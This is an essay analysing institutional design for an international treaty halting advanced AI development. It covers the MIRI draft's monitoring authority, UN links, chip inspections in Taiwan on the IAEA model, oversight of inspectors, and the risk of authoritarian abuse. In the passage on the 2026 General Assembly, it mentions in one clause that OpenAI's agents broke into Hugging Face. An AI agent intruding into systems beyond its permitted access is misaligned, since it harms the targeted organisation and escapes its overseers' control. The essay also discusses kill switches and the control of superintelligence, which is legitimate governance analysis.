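Much of the delay comes from waiting for consensus, which the General Assembly can avoid by voting. In August 1996, India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Geneva conference that had negotiated it. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. In 2017, governments needed only a few weeks of formal talks at the UN to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a majority can finish a text quickly by leaving out the demands of the countries it most needs, and those countries may then refuse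 to join. India still hasn't signed the test-ban treaty, which can't take effect without it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 ban.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests that governments agree on a broad convention and create the institutions through a separate protocol. This could bring countries into the process sooner, but they would still face hard bargaining over inspections later.

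A UN organ would also share the UN's financial problems. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned members that unpaid dues could bring the organization to financial collapse. Independent organizations can run short of cash too, as the IAEA and the OPCW did the same year. But independence can protect a budget from unrelated political disputes. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011, because American law bars funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine. The OPCW, which is not a UN agency, admitted Palestine in 2018 and kept its American funding.

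### Independent bodies with a route to the Council

Founders can make an institution independent and still let it report countries to the Security Council. The IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006 and again in September 2026, without needing the Council's permission either time.

Article XII of the MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that normally come before force. In their commentary on disputes, Scher and colleagues quote the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement to bring grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and add that their own Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". But no article on disputes or enforcement requires such a referral, and the United States or China could block the Executive Council from making one.

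Even without an agreement between the CTB and the UN, the UN Charter would let any member bring a threat to peace to the Security Council. No country could veto its place on the agenda, because procedural questions need only nine votes. In December 2014, the Council took up human rights in North Korea over the objections of China and Russia. An agreement would therefore add little access to the Council, but it could provide better evidence. If the CTB's director-general could send inspectors' findings to the Council without a vote, its members would start from a technical report rather than one superpower's accusation against the other.

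Negotiations on a halt could follow the same order as those on the nuclear treaties. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries won changes, including stronger language on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA's Statute likewise began with a small group of countries and then went to a conference of 81 countries at UN headquarters. The United States and China could first write a halt treaty between themselves, then bring it to the Assembly and accept some changes. This would take longer than the MIRI draft's approach, but other governments would have a reason to regard the treaty as partly theirs.

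### How inspectors work in Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. In October 1971 the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. In *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022), Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that Beijing misinterprets the resolution to shut Taiwan's 23.5 million people out of the UN system. The ministry says China has kept Taiwanese visitors out of UN buildings and stopped Taiwanese journalists from reporting there.

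Taiwan has had more access to bodies outside the UN. It has been a full member of the World Trade Organization since 2002, as a "separate customs territory". It attended the annual assembly of the WHO, a UN agency, as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

Nuclear inspectors get into Taiwan through an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology since the 1950s, on condition that Taiwan used it peacefully and accepted checks. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) shows how the three parties turned those American rights into international inspections:

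- Taiwan promises not to use anything on an agreed list for a military purpose. The list covers what the United States supplied, nuclear material that Taiwan produces with it, and other nuclear material that passes through it.
- The IAEA inspects the listed items, and the United States suspends its own right to inspect them.
- If the agency can't do its job, the items come off the list, the American rights revive, and the agency may tell Washington what it knows.
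- Any of the three can take a dispute to arbitrators, whose majority ruling binds them all.

The parties signed on 6 December 1971. Three days later, the IAEA's board passed its own resolution in Beijing's favor. The resolution's date comes from a cable by the Romanian diplomat Popescu (1972).

The agreement nearly ended. In March 1972, the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) told its ministry that the IAEA's lawyers considered agreements signed before the resolution valid unless the board decided otherwise. The embassy believed that the agency's staff had delayed publishing the text until after a board meeting to avoid a debate. Canada had supplied Taiwan with a research reactor, and that autumn, according to the Romanian diplomat Aninoiu, Beijing told Canada that it rejected any further inspections. The IAEA's staff thought that giving up the inspections would not bring Beijing into the agency,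 and the inspections continued.

The legal basis survived the loss of diplomatic relations. The United States recognized Beijing in 1979, and it and Taiwan now deal with each other through nominally unofficial offices. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* page records that those offices signed a new nuclear agreement, which took effect in June 2014. The 1971 text already covered any agreement that replaced the original. According to the commission's *IAEA* page, Taiwan also accepts unannounced inspections, and in 1998 it agreed by an exchange of letters to the wider access of the Additional Protocol.

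Inspections didn't stop Taiwan from working on a bomb, however. It had a weapons program until 1988 and was one to two years from success when it gave up under American pressure, according to Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). A senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer secretly working for the CIA had given Washington evidence of the program. The arrangement worked because one party, the United States, had spies and enough influence over Taiwan to make it stop.

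### Whether chips could follow the same model

Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, and much of the nuclear agreement's text could be reused. Taiwan's chip factories rely on American machines and software, and the United States already claims authority under its export rules over some chips made abroad with American technology. A three-way agreement could list that equipment and cover every AI chip that Taiwan produces with it, just as the 1971 agreement covers material produced with American reactors. The Netherlands and Japan, which supply other essential machines, should probably join as well. The arbitration clause would give Taiwan a right that ordinary members do not have under the MIRI draft.

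Article I of the draft treaty reserves AI chips and chip factories that need supervision for countries that have joined. Read literally, it would forbid Taiwan to run its factories even if Taiwan followed every rule without joining, so the draft would need an explicit exception for Taiwan.

Article XII is more dangerous. It also allows protective actions against places outside the treaty. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could use an alleged violation as grounds to attack the chip factories there, then veto any finding that it had misused the article. Taiwan would be reckless to accept this. The three-way agreement should rule out protective action in Taiwan unless the arbitrators have first found a serious violation.

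Taiwan would also object to sharing its secrets. Under the draft, the CTB would give the United States and China everything it learns, including details of how the world's best chip factories work. Inspectors from other countries could do the checking instead, and the CTB could give China only the number of chips made, their serial numbers and their destinations. China would need only that information to be sure that no chips were being diverted to a secret American project.

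The need for Beijing's consent is the biggest difference from 1971. Beijing was outside the IAEA then, and the inspections were already routine when it joined in 1984. Under the MIRI draft, it would be on the council from the first day. It might still agree, because uncounted Taiwanese chips are a greater threat to it than an awkward legal formula. It tolerates the name "Taiwan, China" in the IAEA's reports. In the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific, Taiwan takes part in decisions alongside China as a "fishing entity". A halt treaty could admit a "chip-producing entity" on similar terms, which would be fairer than asking Taiwan to open its most valuable industry to inspection without a say in decisions.

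### What governments and companies wanted in 2026

The UN's forum for these questions is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created along with a scientific panel in August 2025. It brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year, with the first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It can't adopt binding rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. Stauffacher would like it to host negotiations on the bargain between safety rules and access, but governments would first have to give it a mandate to negotiate.

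AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the week's main events. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer) briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

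These requests fall well short of a halt. Existing AI safety institutes could write common testing standards without a new organization. Aguirre wanted much more, including a halt to AI that improves itself, but he asked each country to impose that halt through its own laws.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments must act together on AI, as they have on earlier global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that has called for an international AI safety body since May 2023. The IAEA, which deals with nuclear risks, is autonomous, while the WHO, which deals with infectious diseases, is a UN agency. The IAEA is the better model for a halt because the WHO has no right to inspect a country that refuses.

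Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy that may surround the most advanced work, the huge number of users, and the ease with which AI spreads and fits into other systems. The last two are strong objections to controlling all uses of AI, but weaker ones to a halt on large training runs, because inspectors would need to find big clusters of chips rather than every user. Secrecy is a more serious problem for a halt, since a military could hide those clusters.

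The United States and China, the two governments that a halt needs most, disagree about the UN. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his speech that week. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. China has supported an international AI institution within the UN framework since 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Its proposals stress development and national sovereignty, so they don't imply that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

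An autonomous body with a UN agreement could narrow the gap between the United States and China. Washington could describe it as a body created by a separate treaty, with its own council and budget, while Beijing could point to its link with the UN. But Trump objects to international control of any kind, so the United States would have to change its position on a halt before the choice of legal form could help.

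## Checks on the monitoring authority itself

A government wary of international control will want to know who could stop the monitoring authority's officials if they misused their powers. Officials are accountable if someone else can examine what they did, correct it and, if necessary, remove them. The table shows who could do this under the MIRI draft.

| Who holds the power | Who can examine their decisions | Who can correct them | Who can remove them |
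| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director-general | Executive Council | The United States or China, by veto | Executive Council, by consensus |
| CTB inspectors and other staff | Director-general | Director-general, or either superpower by veto | Presumably the director-general |
| US and Chinese inspectors who approve training runs | Their own governments | Their own governments | Their own governments |
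| Executive Council | All members, at a conference every three years | Nobody | Nobody |

The two governments at the top can block each other but answer to no one else. A country that objects to how they run the halt can leave, but it must first give up its large chip clusters.

### What could go wrong

Spying is the most obvious danger. CTB staff would read training data that may include health records, bank records and classified material, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Selective enforcement would be harder to prove than spying, because inspectors who stalled one country's training runs could give a technical excuse each time.

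An agency can also gradually take on work that nobody meant to give it, often called mission creep. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. The CTB can also change which research is restricted, but either superpower can veto the change.

An agency is captured when those it is supposed to restrain come to direct its decisions. A great power can capture an agency through money, intelligence or appointments. A company can do so by offering inspectors future jobs, or by helping to write the list of permitted techniques so that the list suits the company's own methods and shuts out competitors.

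The largest danger is control over the world's computing power. Article VII lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. Article VI lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Hospitals, banks and ministries would depend on some of those chips, so the two governments could threaten to turn them off to win concessions on trade or foreign policy.

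### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, needed to know how Iraq was hiding them. The security services that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. At UNSCOM's request, the United States supplied reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept those services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

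In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that information gathered this way had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment. It argued that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its ruler.

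A separate operation was much harder to defend. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a Washington Post report that American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

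The affair didn't end the inspections by itself. Iraqi troops had fired warning shots at inspectors, and Iraqi officials had confiscated their documents and spied on them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998*. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before these reports appeared. But the affair made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Saddam had insisted for years that the inspectors were CIA agents, and Time magazine observed that the leaks boosted his protests.

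Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler announced he would not seek another term. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring, but wanted UN employees to do it wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, and weapons inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002.

UNSCOM belonged to the UN, but it relied on equipment it hadn't checked and on a government that decided what to share with it. The CTB would have the same weaknesses if it borrowed devices and depended on national intelligence. It would also have to give the United States and China everything it learned, which would permit much of what discredited UNSCOM. Article X requires inspectors to protect secrets and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it sets no penalty for governments that use the information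 for something else.

The treaty should allow governments to use inspection data only to check and enforce the halt. A government that used the data to help its own companies, or to choose military targets unrelated to AI, would violate the treaty. Other members would often struggle to prove such misuse, so it would be safer for the CTB not to collect data it doesn't need.

### The removal of José Bustani

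José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the OPCW had only enough money for 55 percent of that year's planned inspections. The United States blamed Bustani's management, while he blamed an inadequate budget that he said the United States had imposed. The United States also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him.

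Bustani's attempt to send chemical inspectors to Baghdad may have mattered more, because it might have undermined an American argument for war. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy to John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, said Bolton felt that Bustani "had to go" particularly for this reason. Bustani recalled in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that his plans "caused an uproar in Washington".

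Bustani presented himself as a defender of independence, but the American representative accused him of trying to bargain for his job. On 5 April 2002, Bustani wrote to the members' foreign ministers, refusing special treatment for the largest contributors. According to Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the United States received a private offer that same day to choose an American as his deputy.

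A motion asking Bustani to resign had already failed in the OPCW's council in March, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions; it needed 28 votes to pass. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where abstentions don't count. On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Only a third of the OPCW's 145 members voted for the dismissal, a smaller share than the 41 percent of the council that had backed the failed motion. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed.

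Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that he wasn't a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's authority. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments and set the dismissal aside. The judges called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and held that member states could not have "unfettered discretion" to end an appointment, because this would leave officials open to political pressure. They said grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had a chance to present a defense before an independent and impartial body. They didn't rule on Bustani's claim that giving in to American pressure was itself a misuse of authority.

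The ILO Administrative Tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay him what he would have earned until May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages. The United States had still achieved its aim, because he hadn't asked for his job back and the members had chosen an Argentine successor, Rogelio Pfirter, a year earlier (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

UNSCOM had too little control over the government that helped it. Bustani's case raised a different problem, because one government had too much power over him as head of the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no procedure for removing a director-general, so Bustani was unprotected and his critics had no fair way to prove their case. If he had mismanaged the OPCW's money, an independent inquiry could have established it.

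The MIRI draft lets the council recall the director-general but doesn't specify grounds or provide for a hearing. The consensus requirement protects the director-general from one hostile superpower, but not from both together, or from one that stops paying its dues. The treaty should allow removal only if an independent panel finds misconduct or serious incompetence. Because the director-general could change the compute limits overnight, the panel should be able to suspend those powers within days while it investigates. A single six-year term would also be better than the draft's renewable four-year term, since a director-general who wants a second term has to please both governments.

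### Checks already in the drafts

Most of the checks in the MIRI draft, such as the 30-day limit on emergency changes and the council vetoes, protect the United States and China from the CTB. Other countries, companies and researchers have much weaker protection.

The draft tries to protect researchers by keeping the research ban narrow, with exemptions for specific applications. Researchers can also ask whether a project is allowed before they risk a penalty, or ask the CTB to move the ban's boundary. But the same division of the CTB draws the boundary, interprets it and considers requests to change it.

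American controls on encryption are a reason for caution. Until 1996, US arms-export rules treated encryption as a military item. Scher and colleagues say this held back its development and use by private companies. Encryption now protects ordinary messages and online payments.

Countries outside the council would have a representative in the division that controls research, though the draft doesn't specify how the representatives would make decisions. These countries could also propose amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold similar conferences every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement on a final document. The halt's conferences would be more useful if a majority of members could order an independent inquiry and require the council to respond publicly within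 60 days.

The IOCCR plan would place most of the computing power for advanced AI under one organization, but it addresses the danger of doing so more thoroughly. National authorities would continuously monitor the organization's work, and its leaders would serve fixed terms. The organization could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe AI and strengthening defenses. Its data centers would be in remote places so that, if someone captured the organization, states could destroy the centers with limited harm to civilians.

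National observers could notice a secret project that a director-general was hiding from the members. But having more observers creates more opportunities to spy. Only countries with suitable weapons could destroy the data centers. Because the plan relies on governments to keep watch, it also gives citizens little protection if their own government abuses its power.

### Appeals for companies and researchers

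The MIRI draft gives a company no right of appeal if inspectors refuse its training run because they mistakenly think the code uses a banned technique. It also gives a researcher no right of appeal if the CTB tracks where she works because of projects she finished before the treaty existed. Either could ask their government to complain, or could sue the CTB at home, but international organizations usually have immunity in national courts.

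The United Nations had a similar problem with its sanctions. In October 2001, a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and every UN member had to freeze his assets. He didn't see the evidence and couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the European Union regulation that applied the sanctions. In September 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had not been able to defend himself. He stayed on the UN list, but European governments faced a conflict between their own courts and the Security Council.

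The Security Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests from people on the list. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or the case goes to the full Security Council. One government therefore can't keep someone on the list just by withholding its consent. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him. The ombudsperson covers only this list and can't force governments to hand over secret evidence.

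National courts could refuse to enforce the CTB's orders if the people affected had no hearing. A court that let one company resume training could weaken the halt, so a right of appeal would protect the treaty as well as the company. An independent panel could decide appeals within 30 days, and the CTB's order would stay in force until the panel ruled.

The panel should be able to stop the tracking of a researcher outright. It would be safer not to let the panel approve a training run that the authority has refused, because a mistake might be irreversible. The panel could instead order a new review by different inspectors and award compensation if the refusal had been unreasonable. One reader of *A Narrow Path* similarly suggested that regulators control kill switches and that companies be able to sue for damages over a needless shutdown.

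CTB employees would need protection, because inspectors who can lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding are not independent. The treaty could send their employment disputes to the ILO tribunal, which already hears cases from the test-ban organization's staff. *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions* (Fauth, 2006) reports one such case, in which the tribunal found that an employee had been bullied at work. The test-ban treaty isn't in force, so a preparatory body for a halt could presumably join the same system before its own treaty took effect.

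People can appeal only if they know they have been wronged, so the CTB also needs an auditor to look for abuses that nobody has noticed. The IAEA and the OPCW have external auditors from national audit offices, who mainly examine their accounts and management. The CTB's auditor should also examine inspections. The draft already requires logs of who opens a company's training data. An auditor could check whether each person had a reason to open it, and whether similar requests took, say, ten days for American companies but forty for Indian ones.

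Secrecy could hinder oversight. For interviews with researchers, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing intelligence agencies' rule that recipients of information can't pass it on without the supplier's permission. They note that this could keep the information even from oversight bodies. The treaty should exempt the auditor from that rule and let CTB staff report misconduct directly to the auditor.

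### Whether a halt would enable authoritarian rule

Courts and auditors would also help to answer a broader objection, that a halt would make authoritarian rule easier. The argument has four premises:

1. A halt requires governments to gather AI chips in monitored facilities and keep track of people who know how to build AI.
2. Governments could use these powers against critics and competitors.
3. The powers would last a long time, because the halt might last decades.
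4. Nobody outside the governments in charge could reliably stop the abuse.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the centralized chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. The monitoring would affect few people directly at first, since hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s. But if the research ban failed and training kept getting more efficient, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor those, and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. The risk of misuse would therefore become much more worrying over time.

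The risk of abuse is greatest in countries that already persecute their critics. Every member would have to punish banned research, and Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe. They suggest governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could falsely accuse a dissident computer scientist of banned research and cite the treaty as its reason. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers but not to people who face false accusations.

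Emergency powers can last. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it, and the rule is still in force. Countries outside the council couldn't overrule it, and the draft gives individuals no way to appeal.

Scher and colleagues reply that an unchecked race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and they might keep that power permanently. A halt would prevent this and give countries time to build better institutions. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse of any new authority.

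The IOCCR plan adds that a race could damage democracy even if no company or country won it. Governments that let AI make decisions without human approval could move faster than those that didn't, so democracies would face pressure to weaken their safeguards. Governments would also depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and so might have less reason to listen to them.

The reply about the concentration of power is persuasive. Two rival governments that can block each other are less dangerous than ten people with an obedient superintelligence. But the argument assumes someone can build a superintelligence that obeys, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely without a long pause. Readers who share that doubt would support a halt mainly to avoid extinction. Those who think superintelligence is far off would compare the halt's surveillance with life today and find the halt worse.

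The reply also doesn't show that a halt needs powers as unchecked as those in the draft. A halt with appeals, audits and a fair procedure for removing the director-general would prevent the same race with less risk of abuse. Scher and colleagues mention transparency as a safeguard, but their draft doesn't require the CTB to publish anything about its own conduct. It only allows the CTB to publish detailed information about the models it tests, and only when the director-general thinks this may reduce the risk of extinction.

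The reply is least complete on how the halt would end. If a single supervised project eventually built a superintelligence, whoever controlled that project would have the power that Scher and colleagues fear giving to a company. Under the draft, the two governments most likely to gain from such a project would decide when to allow it. The treaty should require the wider membership to agree on who would control such a system before anyone starts to build it.
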